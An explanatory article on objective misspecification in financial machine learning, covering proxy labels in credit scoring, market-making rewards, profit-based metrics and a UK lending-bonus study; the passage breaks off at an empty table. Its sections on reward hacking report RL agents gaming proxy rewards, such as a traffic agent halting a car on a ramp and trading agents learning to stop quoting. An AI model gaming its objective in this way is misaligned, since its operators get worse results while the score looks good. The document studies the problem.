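# Objective misspecification in financial machine learning: when a model's target departs from the business goal

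## What does it mean for a financial model to have the wrong objective?

Objective misspecification is a mismatch between what a machine-learning model optimises and what its owner wants, so that a better score for the model can come with a worse result for the owner. In finance, the problem can arise wherever a firm hands decisions to a model, such as which loan applicants to approve, what prices to quote or how large a position to hold. The firm's business objective is usually lasting profit at a tolerable risk and within the law. A training algorithm cannot optimise this objective directly, because nobody can compute it for a single application or trade when the model needs feedback. The firm therefore uses a proxy, a measurable substitute such as the accuracy of default predictions or the day's trading profit.

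The objective is usually replaced more than once on the way to a decision, and every stage leaves something out. Managers turn the objective into a reportable performance indicator. Data scientists turn the indicator into a label (the recorded outcome that a predictive model learns to predict) or a reward (a number that an agent receives after each step). A formula then combines the labels or rewards into one score, which the model is trained to improve, and a decision rule converts the model's output into an action.

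The two kinds of training that matter here are supervised learning and reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, the model makes predictions for past cases with known outcomes, a loss function scores the errors, and training adjusts the model to lower the average loss. Most credit scoring works this way. In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, without being given the right answers. Its rule for picking actions is called its policy, written $\pi$. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) restates the standard set-up, in which the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, $J(\pi)$, with later rewards counting for less. Most of the trading agents in the research literature learn this way.

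### A lender's chain

The managers of a consumer lender that makes five-year loans might track the default rate, which is easy to report but leaves out interest income and the good customers the lender turned away. The label used to train the model can narrow the target further. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives a typical example, in which a bank wants to know about "creditworthiness" and ends up predicting the probability of a missed payment. If the lender labels a loan as bad when the borrower defaults within twelve months and as good otherwise, the label also leaves out the size of the loss and everything that happens in the other four years.

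The loss function leaves out more of the lender's goal. A common loss function equals $-\ln p$ when a borrower defaults and $-\ln(1-p)$ when the borrower repays, where $p$ is the model's estimated probability of default. A prediction of 10% gives a value of 2.30 if the borrower defaults and 0.11 if not, whether the loan is for 1,000 or 50,000. Finally, the lender sets a cutoff, say 5%, and approves everyone below it. An applicant at 6% who would have paid a high interest rate is refused just like an applicant at 60%. These choices are reasonable and make the problem easier to handle, but even a perfect estimate of $p$ would address a narrower question than the one the lender started with.

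*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes how this happens inside a company. One of the researchers spent six months of 2017 as a data scientist at a large American firm and followed a project at a subsidiary, given the pseudonym CarCorp. CarCorp sold car dealers "leads", the details of people with poor or thin credit records who wanted a car loan. It wanted dealers to keep buying, and managers took this to require better leads. A better lead came to mean one that a particular dealer could finance, as shown by the dealer's past approvals. Few dealers shared those, so the team used credit scores instead. Market wisdom held that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances, so the task became sorting people into two groups, above 500 and below.

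The earlier version of the task was to predict which dealer would finance which person, but the final version left out the dealers. The model also did poorly at this revised task. CarCorp had credit scores for only about a tenth of its leads, often as ranges that spanned 500, and the classifier did little better than chance on people near that cutoff. The case is good evidence of how a series of reasonable decisions can move a target away from the goal. The company halted the project before deploying a model, so we can't know from this case how much harm the finished model would have done.

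### A market maker's chain

A market maker quotes one price to buy and a higher price to sell, and earns the difference, called the spread. Spooner and Savani (2018), in *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning*, describe the simple ideal as earning the spread repeatedly while keeping inventory (the quantity of the asset held) low. In their example, a trader bids 99.50 and asks 101.00 for 100 units each. If both orders execute, the trader makes 150. If only the bid executes, the trader owns 100 units and gains or loses money as the price moves.

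The obvious performance indicator is profit and loss. Conduct is missing from it, and so is the amount of risk behind the profit. The obvious reward is the change in profit and loss at each step, which Spooner and Savani write as

$$\Psi = \psi_a + \psi_b + \text{Inv}\cdot\Delta m.$$

Here $\psi_a$ and $\psi_b$ are the gains on executed sell and buy orders, measured against the mid-price (halfway between the best bid and the best ask), and $\text{Inv}\cdot\Delta m$ is the inventory multiplied by the change in the mid-price. With the mid-price at 100.25, the lone purchase at 99.50 earns $100 \times 0.75 = 75$. If the mid-price then rises by 2.00, the inventory term adds 200, which is more than the whole spread on a completed pair of trades. The agent receives a single number that does not separate gains from making a market and gains from betting on the price. In simulations on historical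 order data for ten securities, Spooner and Savani found that this plain reward often made learning unstable and performed unsatisfactorily on new data. They then tested rewards that dampen the inventory term.

Training then maximises the expected sum of these rewards, which does not reflect how much returns vary. A policy that earns 100 every day scores the same as one that earns 200 on most days and occasionally loses enough to bring the average down to 100. Finally, the outcome depends on which actions the agent may take. Spooner and Savani's agent had to keep quoting on both sides unless it hit an inventory limit. Where an agent may also decline to quote, the same kind of reward can produce idleness. Lejmi (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books*, a master's thesis at the London School of Economics, defines the market maker's objective as providing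 liquidity, which means standing ready to trade. On recorded order flow, the agent's trades come disproportionately from better-informed counterparties. Quoting therefore tends to lose money, and an agent can learn that doing nothing always earns exactly zero.

An inventory penalty further raises the relative reward for doing nothing, so Lejmi took inventory control out of the reward and instead imposed a hard cap and a loss stop. The redesigned agent quoted more often and lost less than a baseline retrained on the same data. This is only modest support for the idea, because the redesign also changed the agent's observations and actions, each configuration had one training run, and testing on held-out markets did not establish a positive average result for any agent.

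### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) traces it to a 1975 paper by the economist Charles Goodhart on British monetary management. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey about language models, describes a mechanism that carries over to finance fairly well. Early in training, a higher proxy score goes with better real performance. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards cases that were rare in the data behind the proxy, where a higher score no longer goes with better performance. Researchers use the term reward hacking when an agent raises its proxy reward in a way that lowers the result the designer wanted.

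Skalse and colleagues made this precise. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected total of the true reward under policy $\pi$, and $J_2(\pi)$ the expected total of the proxy. The pair is hackable, relative to a given environment and set of policies, if that set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A model has the wrong objective if its proxy reward ranks at least one pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. Suppose a trading desk cares about profit after a charge for risk. Policy A earns 100 a day from the spread and carries a risk charge of 5, for a net value of 95. Policy B earns 130, mostly from positions it holds, but carries a risk charge of 70, for a net value of 60. Raw profit ranks B above A, although A is worth more to the desk.

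The condition is very hard to escape. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may randomise freely among its actions, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally. This is because expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state. If two such functions do not rise in the same direction, some small change of policy raises one and lowers the other, and free randomisation makes that change available. With a finite list of policies, however, useful unhackable proxies always exist. A firm that lets an agent choose among five approved quoting rules is therefore in a better position than one that lets it invent its own, although it still has to check whether its proxy is unhackable.

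Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition may be too strict, because it counts pairs of policies that would never arise in training. They write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Liu and colleagues use a looser definition, taken from work by Cassidy Laidlaw and others. It starts with a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking has occurred if the policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This definition is probably more useful to a firm, which generally already has a reference policy, such as last year's scorecard or the quoting rule now in use.

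### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts the errors in a proxy objective into three types, which helps a designer know where to look. The paper illustrates them with road traffic, but each type has a close counterpart in finance.

A proxy has the wrong weights (their term is misweighting) when it contains the right ingredients in the wrong proportions. Market-making rewards often subtract a penalty for inventory, and *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the common form $-\gamma|Q|$, where $Q$ is the quantity held. Suppose the desk puts the risk cost of holding one unit for one step at 0.05, but the designer sets $\gamma$ at 0.01. When the agent expects the price to rise by 0.03, it expects a reward of 0.02 for each unit it holds, while the desk would count a loss of 0.02.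 The designer can't find the right value of $\gamma$ in the market data. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that market making has several goals, and that combining them into a single reward requires knowing in advance how the firm trades one off against another.

Wrong concept (ontological misspecification) means that the proxy measures a different quantity from the one wanted. Pan and colleagues' example is using average speed in place of average commute time. A lender does the same when it uses default in place of profit, since a borrower who never defaults can still earn the lender nothing. Wrong scope means that the measurement covers only part of the domain. A city that monitors speed only on highways may push congestion into side streets. Similarly, a lender that labels five-year loans by their first twelve months counts a loan that defaults in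 month fourteen as a success, so a model trained on that label is not penalized for approving loans that go bad in the second year. The boundaries between categories are not sharp, because omitting a cost could be seen as giving it a weight of zero, yet Pan and colleagues class one such case as a wrong concept.

They also tested how much damage the errors do by training agents of increasing size on nine faulty proxies in four simulated settings (traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and an Atari game), then scoring them on the true reward. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents grew more capable, and in four of those five it fell abruptly. In one traffic simulation, small networks learned to merge a car onto a highway smoothly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp permanently so that nobody on the highway had to brake, which raised the average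 speed but lengthened the average commute. The proxy and the true reward had a strong positive correlation in most of the settings, so a good correlation in past data offers little reassurance.

In the main comparison, one of the four wrong-weight proxies did harm, as did three of the four wrong-concept proxies and the only wrong-scope proxy. Nine cases are too few to conclude that wrong weights are the least harmful type, and one of the other three wrong-weight proxies lowered the true reward when training ran for longer. None of the nine cases came from lending or trading.

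### Telling a wrong objective from other failures

Many models lose money for reasons unrelated to their objective. A default model fitted to 2,000 loans may be inaccurate because of estimation error. A model fitted in a boom may fail in a recession because the relation between income and default has changed, which is drift. A programmer may reverse a sign, so that the system approves the applicants it should reject, which is an execution mistake. The remedies are more data, newer data and corrected code, respectively, none of which fixes a wrong objective.

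An objective is wrong if a perfect optimiser with unlimited data would still fail the business objective, even when the firm's systems carry out its output exactly. This test adapts a definition in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, which concerns whether every model that performs optimally on an objective, in the limit of perfect training and infinite data, would behave as people want. The twelve-month lender fails the test because even a perfect model would estimate only each applicant's chance of defaulting in the first year, not the chance of a default in month fourteen. The lender with 2,000 loans may pass, because its problem disappears as it collects more data.

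Commenters on the post asked where the unlimited data would come from. A model trained on unlimited loans from the boom would never learn about the recession. To separate drift from misspecification, the imaginary data must come from the conditions in which the model will be used. The post's author agreed that deployment was the relevant setting and that the idea "gets tricky" there. It is harder still to apply when the model's own decisions change those conditions, as credit decisions do.

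The test also doesn't show how urgent the problem is. A proxy that would ruin the firm if optimised perfectly may work well enough when optimised weakly, as it did with Pan and colleagues' small networks. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, note that most published examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. In their mathematical model, which concerns systems far more capable than any credit score, the danger under a wrong objective comes from the system's competence. This suggests that if a larger model or longer training improves the proxy but worsens the business result, estimation error is unlikely to be the cause.

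Often there is no definite business objective to compare the model with. At CarCorp, some staff thought a good lead depended on the person's salary, and others thought it depended on whether the dealer had the desired car in stock. Passi and Barocas found that the goal itself shifted as the team tried out ways to measure it. By the end, a business analyst was attributing the project's failure to the difficulty of predicting credit scores, without mentioning what dealers wanted. The objective can also be unclear in market making. Lejmi treats an agent that stops quoting as a failure, but in earlier simulations that Lejmi reviews, a market maker free to abstain earned better returns for its risk. An exchange that pays for liquidity and a shareholder in the trading firm could therefore disagree about whether an agent that stops quoting has failed.

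## Why can a good predictor of default lose a lender money?

A lender can know every applicant's probability of default exactly and still pick unprofitable loans. Profit also depends on how much the lender earns when a borrower repays and how much it loses when a borrower does not. A lender that applies the same default cutoff to every loan ignores how these amounts vary between loans. Most of the evidence on how much this costs lenders comes from real loan records, although researchers often had to estimate the profit on each loan.

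### Expected profit and the break-even cutoff

Let $p$ be the probability of default. Let $r$ be the net margin, meaning what the lender earns per unit lent, after funding and running costs, if the borrower repays in full. Let $L$ be the loss given default. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that a borrower who defaults does so before repaying anything, so that $L$ applies to the whole loan. The lender gains $r$ with probability $1-p$ and loses $L$ with probability $p$. The expected profit per unit lent is therefore

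$$(1-p)r - pL.$$

The loan is worth making if this is above zero. Collecting the terms in $p$ gives $r > p(r+L)$, so the lender breaks even at

$$p^* = \frac{r}{r+L}$$

and should approve the loan if $p$ is lower than $p^*$. A higher margin raises the cutoff, and a heavier loss lowers it. The table applies the two formulas to three loans of 1,000, each with a loss given default of 60%.

| Loan | $p$ | $r$ | Expected margin | Expected loss | Expected profit | Break-even cutoff |
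|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 3% | 28.8 | 24.0 | +4.8 | 4.76% |
| B | 4% | 2% | 19.2 | 24.0 | −4.8 | 3.23% |
| C | 12% | 15% | 132.0 | 72.0 | +60.0 | 20.00% |

Ranking by default risk puts loan C last, though it is by far the most profitable. A lender with a 5% cutoff approves A and B, refuses C and expects to earn nothing. A lender that compares each loan's default probability with that loan's break-even cutoff approves A and C and expects to earn 64.8. No single cutoff on $p$ can match this, because A and B have the same probability of default. With the best single cutoff, the lender approves all three loans and expects to earn 60.

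If every loan had the same margin and the same loss given default, ranking loans by default risk would also rank them by profit, and the lender would need only one cutoff, set in the right place. A default model can therefore lose a lender money either because the cutoff is wrong for the portfolio as a whole or because the loans differ in ways that no single cutoff captures.

### What AUC leaves out

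Developers often choose between default models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer. With 100 defaulters and 900 repayers, there are 90,000 defaulter-repayer pairs, and AUC is the share the model ranks correctly, counting ties as half.

AUC gives every pair of a defaulter and a non-defaulter equal weight, whatever the size of their loans. If one model misranks a defaulter who borrowed 1,000 and another makes the same mistake with a defaulter who borrowed 50,000, their AUCs are the same. Doubling the margin on every loan would also leave AUC unchanged, even though many more loans would be worth granting.

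AUC also depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show whether a cutoff is in the right place. Suppose a model's estimates are half the true probability of default for every applicant. The order and the AUC stay the same, but Loan B's estimate is now 2%, below its break-even cutoff of 3.23%. The lender approves the loan, expecting to earn 7.6, when the true expectation is a loss of 4.8.

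Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, note that every metric implies some cost for each type of error, and that the costs implied by AUC vary from one classifier to another. A lender that compares two scorecards by AUC is in effect assigning different error costs to each, even though it would use either one on the same loan book.

### Expected Maximum Profit

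In *Development and application of consumer credit scoring models using profit-based classification measures*, Verbraken, Bravo and colleagues (2014) proposed a measure that accounts for the costs. Their Expected Maximum Profit (EMP) is the extra profit a model can bring compared with granting every loan, as a percentage of the amount lent.

The calculation starts from the lender that grants everything. Rejecting an applicant who would have defaulted saves $L$ per unit lent, where $L$ is now the share of the original loan that the lender would have lost. Rejecting an applicant who would have repaid forgoes $r$. Let $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ be the shares of defaulters and repayers among applicants, and let $F_0(t)$ and $F_1(t)$ be the fractions of each group that a cutoff $t$ rejects. The gain from using the model is

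$$G(t) = L\,\pi_0 F_0(t) - r\,\pi_1 F_1(t).$$

Suppose that 20% of applicants would default, $L$ is 60% and $r$ is 15%. A cutoff that rejects half of the defaulters and 15% of the repayers gains $0.060 - 0.018 = 0.042$ per unit lent. A stricter cutoff that rejects 70% of the defaulters and 40% of the repayers gains less, $0.084 - 0.048 = 0.036$, even though it catches more defaulters.

The gain is highest at the break-even cutoff derived above, $p = r/(r+L)$. Tightening the cutoff slightly rejects a small extra group of applicants, with default rate $p$. This raises the gain as long as the losses avoided in that group exceed the margins forgone, or $pL > (1-p)r$, which stops being true at the break-even cutoff.

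The lender doesn't know $L$ in advance, however. In the loan data that Verbraken and colleagues used, many defaulted loans ended in full recovery, a smaller number in total loss, and the rest were spread roughly evenly in between. They therefore give $L$ a probability distribution $h(L)$ with one lump at 0, another at 1 and a flat stretch between them. For each possible $L$ they find the best cutoff, $T(L)$, and then they average the resulting gains:

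$$\text{EMP} = \int_0^1 G(T(L);\,L)\,h(L)\,dL.$$

The same averaging gives the fraction of applicants to reject, which the lender converts into a cutoff. EMP is an upper bound on the profit available from the model because it uses the best cutoff for each value of $L$, as if the lender knew $L$ when deciding.

Since $L$ can't exceed 1, some cutoffs are never optimal, and EMP doesn't count a model's performance at those cutoffs. Verbraken and colleagues illustrate the difference between EMP and AUC with four made-up models that all have an AUC of 0.65. With a default rate of 20% and a return of 26.44%, their EMPs range from 0.76% to 1.65% of the amount lent, so the best model is worth more than twice as much as the worst. The share of applicants the lender should reject ranges from 2.7% to 14.5%.

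They then tested the measure on a government organisation's loans to very small businesses between 1997 and 2007. One dataset held 37,492 loans to new borrowers, of whom 30.56% defaulted, and the other held 103,466 loans to returning borrowers, of whom 20.47% defaulted. The average loan was a little over 1,100 euros. They fitted neural networks and logistic regressions (the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes) and used accuracy, AUC or EMP to choose the network settings and the cutoff. They then calculated the profit on a fifth of the loans, which they had set aside for testing.

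| Total profit on test loans, euros | Chosen by accuracy | Chosen by AUC | Chosen by EMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, new borrowers | 718,304 | 719,754 | 764,680 |
| Neural network, returning borrowers | 3,751,123 | 3,662,233 | 3,781,266 |
| Logistic regression, new borrowers | 691,468 | 691,468 | 691,485 |
| Logistic regression, returning borrowers | 3,648,778 | 3,528,172 | 3,687,437 |

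EMP earned the most in every row, but its lead varied widely. For new borrowers, it earned 6.2% more than AUC with the neural network but a negligible 17 euros more with logistic regression. For returning borrowers, its lead over plain accuracy was about 1%. The results come from one split of each dataset, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Most of the gain seems to have come from the cutoff. For new borrowers, selecting by AUC and by EMP gave the same network settings, so the cutoff is the likely source of the 6.2% gain. Logistic regression had no settings to choose, so its whole difference came from the cutoff. The AUC-based rule was too strict, even though Verbraken and colleagues had given it a cutoff based on the cost of each type of error. Among new borrowers, it earned more per loan than the EMP-based rule (129.92 euros against 124.84) but granted 585 fewer loans, so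 a lender that compared the two by average profit per loan would have picked the one with the lower total profit.

EMP uses a single return for all loans, so it could not separate loan A from loan B in the example above. It is also sensitive to its inputs. Replacing the observed pattern of losses with a textbook distribution cut the result by about 10% among returning borrowers, and overestimating the return did clear harm by leading the lender to accept too many bad risks.

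### A separate cutoff for each loan

Lieli and White, in *The Construction of Empirical Credit Scoring Rules Based on Maximization Principles*, test cutoffs that vary with the terms of the loan. They derive the same kind of break-even rule from the present value of the repayments and conclude that a uniform cutoff is generally not optimal for a lender that wants to maximise expected profit.

Their data covered 1,000 consumer loans from a German bank in the early 1980s, of which 300 went bad. They fitted a logistic regression to 600 loans and applied it to the other 400 in two ways, with one fixed cutoff and with a cutoff calculated for each loan. They set the fixed cutoff so that both rules approved the same share of the 600 loans used for fitting. They also tried a rule fitted to maximise profit directly. They repeated the exercise 250 times with different random splits, because the results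 depended heavily on the split.

On the 400 held-out loans, the fixed cutoff lost an average of 4.30 German marks per applicant, where zero means doing as well as government bonds. The same default model with a separate cutoff for each loan gained 9.41, and the rule fitted to profit gained 16.12. About two-thirds of the total improvement therefore came from changing only the cutoff.

The three rules each approved about 45% of applicants. Among the approved loans, 87.5% were good under the fixed cutoff, 86.9% under the loan-specific cutoffs and 85.7% under the rule fitted to profit. The more profitable a rule was, the more of its approved loans defaulted, so a manager who tracked only the default rate would have ranked the three rules in reverse order of profit.

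The amounts themselves deserve little weight, and Lieli and White describe the exercise as an illustration. The data did not include interest rates, so they assumed a rate 10 percentage points above government bonds. They also assumed that the bank recovers 95% of the smallest loans and only 50% of the largest, partly to emphasise the role of a variable cutoff. This assumption makes the loans' break-even points differ more, which favours cutoffs that vary by loan.

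### Scoring profit instead of default

A lender could also predict monetary amounts instead of default. Finlay (2008), in *Credit scoring for profitability objectives*, argues that classifying customers as good or bad payers misspecifies what commercial lenders want, and that continuous amounts such as bad debt, revenue and profit contribution describe it better. In his comparison, models of these amounts outperformed models of default. Scoring functions tuned to profit contribution also did better than functions fitted by minimising squared error, which suggests that changing the training objective as well as the target helps.

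A good predictor of default can lose a lender money partly because default and loss are different events. *The Advantage of Case-Tailored Information Metrics for the Development of Predictive Models* (2022) examines 54,160 apartment-building loans acquired by Fannie Mae, which buys and guarantees American mortgages. The study uses two definitions of a bad loan. One is a loan whose payments fall more than 90 days behind within the next five years, and the other is a loan that ends in foreclosure. Under the 90-day definition, the average loss on a bad loan was close to zero, and many bad loans made money. When the researchers assumed lower servicing costs, the average bad loan earned a profit of $118,050.

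In the formula, $L$ was around zero or negative for many of these loans. If $L$ is negative, the expected profit is positive at any probability of default, so no cutoff on $p$ makes sense. The researchers think Fannie Mae's partly public role may explain the pattern, since borrowers in trouble may get favourable refinancing. A purely commercial lender might see fewer profitable defaults.

The study also compares three measures for choosing a model's input variables, settings and cutoff: AUC, EMP and a simpler one called Calculated Profit, which adds up the profit or loss on every loan the model would approve. Calculated Profit gave the most profitable portfolio in every comparison. In the main test, that portfolio earned up to about 4% more than the one chosen with EMP and up to 21.3% more than the one chosen with AUC. Choosing between logistic regression and a modern machine-learning method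 changed profit by at most 6.56%.

The 21.3% probably overstates the problem with AUC itself. The AUC-based models used a cutoff that treats both kinds of error as about equally costly, a poor choice for loans where default cost so little. A lender that used AUC to pick the model and the break-even formula to set the cutoff would presumably have lost less. The comparison with EMP is more informative. In simulated samples drawn from the same loans, EMP did about as well as Calculated Profit when losses followed the pattern EMP assumes, and did worse when they did not.

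*Enhancing Profit Measures of Customer's Profitability in Revolving Retail Credit*, by Sánchez Barrios, Andreeva and Ansell, studies revolving credit, where the gap between default and loss should be especially wide. Customers can keep borrowing up to a limit, and someone who falls behind may later catch up and pay interest on the arrears. This can be profitable for the lender, possibly at the customer's expense. The lender in the study was a Colombian company that offered credit, mainly to people on low incomes, for purchases from partner shops. The researchers followed 35,565 customers for 30 months each and calculated how much every customer had earned the company.

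They then built a default scorecard and compared the profit that would have been lost by following it with the net losses on the unsuitable customers it would have let in. The lost profit was 81 times the net losses at a 52% acceptance rate, and still 11 times at 89%. They conclude that rejecting profitable defaulters costs more than accepting unprofitable customers who do not default.

This is weaker evidence against default scoring than it seems. The scorecard had an AUC of about 0.60, not far above the 0.50 expected by chance, so it would have turned away many good customers by mistake. A better default model would reduce this estimation error. Defaulters also brought in only 1% to 2% of the company's profit, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that rejecting defaulters cost more than rejecting repayers by mistake. The study shows that some defaulters are profitable,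 but a lender can't tell from its ratios how much it would gain by changing the target.

A lender that uses profit scoring must also decide how to measure profit. Sánchez Barrios and colleagues compared total profit with profit relative to the balance the customer still owed, and found that the two measures ranked customers differently. A customer who earns the lender 100 on a balance of 2,000 would rank above one who earns 60 on a balance of 300 by total profit, but below that customer by profit relative to balance.

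### Choosing a metric today

Researchers have recently moved from criticising AUC to studying which decisions each metric suits. Lombardo and colleagues propose Weighted Accuracy, which weights each correct prediction in proportion to the cost of getting it wrong. For a lender, correctly identifying a borrower who will default has weight $L/(r+L)$, and correctly identifying one who will repay has weight $r/(r+L)$.

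Their worked example translates easily to loans. Suppose that 20 of 100 applicants would default, and that accepting a defaulter costs 9 units while refusing a repayer costs 1. A model that approves everyone has an accuracy of 80%. Another model identifies 15 of the 20 defaulters but wrongly refuses 30 repayers, so its accuracy is only 65%. Yet the first model's errors cost 180 units and the second's cost 75. Weighted Accuracy correctly ranks the second model higher, at about 71% compared with 31% for the first.

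Lombardo and colleagues prove that Weighted Accuracy always ranks models by total cost if the costs are the same for every case. Loans don't meet this condition because their sizes and margins differ. When the researchers tested costs that varied from case to case, the metric still tracked total cost well in almost all scenarios. However, a lender that knows the terms of each loan can calculate total cost directly.

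In *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) consider the more general case in which the developer doesn't know the costs. They call a metric decision-aligned if it ranks models in exactly the order of their average usefulness, for some weighting of the decisions the models might be used for. For yes-or-no decisions, each ratio of costs corresponds to a cutoff $c$, which for a lender is $r/(r+L)$. A metric's implied weighting of these cutoffs shows which lenders it suits.

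Accuracy puts all its weight on a cutoff of 50%. This would suit a lender that earns as much on a good loan as it loses on a bad one, which is far from ordinary lending. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, weights all cutoffs from 0 to 1 equally. The logarithmic loss used to train most default models weights each cutoff $c$ by $1/(c(1-c))$, which is about 21 at 5% and 4 at 50%, and grows without limit towards 0 and 1. Schneider and colleagues call all three weightings pathological. For a lender with break-even cutoffs between 3% and 20%, logarithmic loss at least gives more weight to the relevant cutoffs than accuracy does.

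They also prove that no weighting of yes-or-no decisions reproduces a ranking metric or the usual measures of calibration (how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies). This is because a lender's profit is a sum over loans, so changing one applicant's score affects profit only if the score crosses the cutoff for that loan, whereas the effect on a ranking metric depends on where all the other applicants rank.

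They propose averaging the model's usefulness over a plausible range of cutoffs. They report that such metrics tracked economic payoffs reliably in case studies of credit approval and peer-to-peer lending. The advantage can be small, though. In a third case study, on selling wind power, the typical rank correlation between their metrics and the payoff was only 0.16, and it was negative in some test samples.

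### The case for default models

Lenders can still benefit from predicting default. In most of these comparisons, the default models remained useful when used with a sensible cutoff. Even Calculated Profit was only a way to choose among models that predicted default.

Default is also a more stable target than profit, because each loan counts equally in a default model, while a few very large loans can dominate total profit. In the Fannie Mae simulations, a sample's result often depended on whether the model had accepted one or two huge loans, and the researchers had to exclude the largest 10% of loans. Lieli and White's rule fitted to profit earned 51.21 marks per applicant on the loans used to fit it but only 16.12 on new ones. It still came first, but a lender relying on the first figure would have expected about three times the profit it actually earned.

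Regulation gives banks another reason to predict default. Under the Basel rules, the international standards for bank capital, a bank that uses its own models to calculate its capital has to estimate probabilities of default anyway. Verbraken and colleagues point out that black-box neural networks conflict with the transparency these rules require in lending, and they used the networks only as a benchmark. According to the Fannie Mae study, logistic regression remains popular because it is stable on small samples, unlikely to overfit and easy to explain. In that study, the best logistic regression models also earned at least as much as the best machine-learning models.

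A lender can therefore keep its default model and calculate profit separately. It takes $p$ from the model, $r$ from the loan contract and its own accounts, and $L$ from a second model or past recoveries, then uses the formula to calculate expected profit. The lender can check each part on its own, and if funding costs rise, it can update $r$ without retraining the default model. Lieli and White's results suggest that this arrangement captures much of the available gain, at least under their assumptions.

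It does require the default model to estimate the level of $p$ accurately as well as rank borrowers well, since any error in $p$ affects the profit estimate. The inputs also have to be consistent with one another. Raising the margin on loan B from 2% to 3% turns an expected loss of 4.8 into an expected profit of 4.8, but only if the borrower's risk stays at 4%. If the higher payments raise it to 5%, the expected result is a loss of 1.5. This is a realistic concern, as Sánchez Barrios and colleagues found that customers with higher instalments were more likely to default.

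The calculation works best for a fixed-term loan that the borrower either repays in full or stops repaying. It works less well for revolving credit, because two customers with the same probability of default can borrow very different amounts for very different lengths of time. For revolving credit, the lender also has to predict balances, interest and recoveries, and the case for modelling profit directly is much stronger.

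## Whose gain should a lending model maximise, and over what period?

A lender that scores borrowers on profit instead of default must also choose the period over which to measure it. Suppose one borrower takes £300, repays on schedule, never returns and earns the lender £100. Another misses payments in the second month, catches up, keeps borrowing for two years and earns the lender £400. A three-month profit target favours the first borrower, but extending it to two years favours the second. The second borrower paid that £400, so a longer period makes it harder to avoid asking whose gain the model should maximise.

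The best evidence on the choice of period comes from *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021), which studies loans from a high-cost lender in the United Kingdom. People made the lending decisions, but their bonuses depended on a measure similar to the label of a default model.

### A bonus based on the first few months

The lender's first loans averaged £290, lasted about five and a half months and had an annual interest rate of 663%. After a month in good standing, a borrower could "top up" the loan by borrowing back up to the original amount. Most of the profit came from top-ups over the next one to two years. Repayment of the original loan explained only about 25% of the variation in long-run profit.

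Loan examiners in the branches approved or rejected each new applicant but had no say over the amount or the interest rate. Their bonus rose with the number of loans they issued and fell with the number that defaulted in the first few months. The lender did not tie their pay to the long-run profit on their loans because examiners had a six-month turnover rate of 62%, and many would have left before anyone could measure that profit.

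Dobbie and colleagues use a simple model to show how such a bonus can disadvantage a group even if examiners have no prejudice and predict accurately. Let $\Pi$ be an applicant's expected long-run profit, and let $\beta_g$ measure how strongly long-run profit shows up in the short-run outcome for group $g$. The examiner receives a bonus of $b$ per unit of the short-run outcome and approves the loan if $b\beta_g\Pi \geq t$, where $t$ is the perceived cost of approving it. In terms of long-run profit, the applicant must therefore reach

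$$\Pi \geq \frac{t}{b\,\beta_g}.$$

If $t/b$ is £50, a group with $\beta_g = 0.5$ needs an expected profit of £100, while a group with $\beta_g = 0.25$ needs £200. The second group might be people with irregular incomes, who often miss early payments but remain good customers. If $\beta_g$ were equally low for everyone, the lender would still lose profit, but both groups would need the same expected profit.

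### Finding the profit on marginal applicants

Dobbie and colleagues test whether some groups face a higher bar by comparing marginal applicants, the people an examiner only just approves or only just rejects. If examiners judge everyone by long-run profit and apply the same bar, marginal applicants from every group should earn the lender the same amount. Average profits can't show whether the bar is the same, because two groups can both face a bar of £100 and still differ on average if one includes more people far above it.

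The lender's way of assigning applicants to examiners made it possible to identify the marginal ones. It assigned each new applicant by blind rotation to an examiner working that day, except that foreign-born applicants went only to examiners of the same background. Among applicants of the same nationality at the same branch in the same month, the choice of examiner was therefore as good as random, and some examiners were much more lenient than others.

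Suppose a lenient examiner's applicants take up loans 70% of the time and earn the lender an average of £190 per applicant, counting those without a loan as zero. A strict examiner's applicants take up loans 60% of the time and earn £160. The two groups are alike on average, so the extra £30 must come from the extra 10% of applicants who borrowed. Dividing £30 by 0.10 gives a profit of £300 per marginal borrower. Dobbie and colleagues applied a statistical version of this calculation to 45,507 first-time applicants and 254 examiners.

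The method assumes that examiners affect profit only by deciding who gets a loan, and that a lenient examiner would approve anyone a strict one would. The first assumption is plausible because examiners met applicants once and could not set the terms. The researchers partly checked the second by confirming that examiners who were lenient with one group tended to be lenient with others.

The researchers measured long-run profit as everything the borrower paid minus everything the lender paid out, on the first loan and all later ones. They compared marginal applicants in each pair of groups.

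| Marginal applicants compared | Difference in long-run profit | Difference in first-loan default rate |
|---|---|---|
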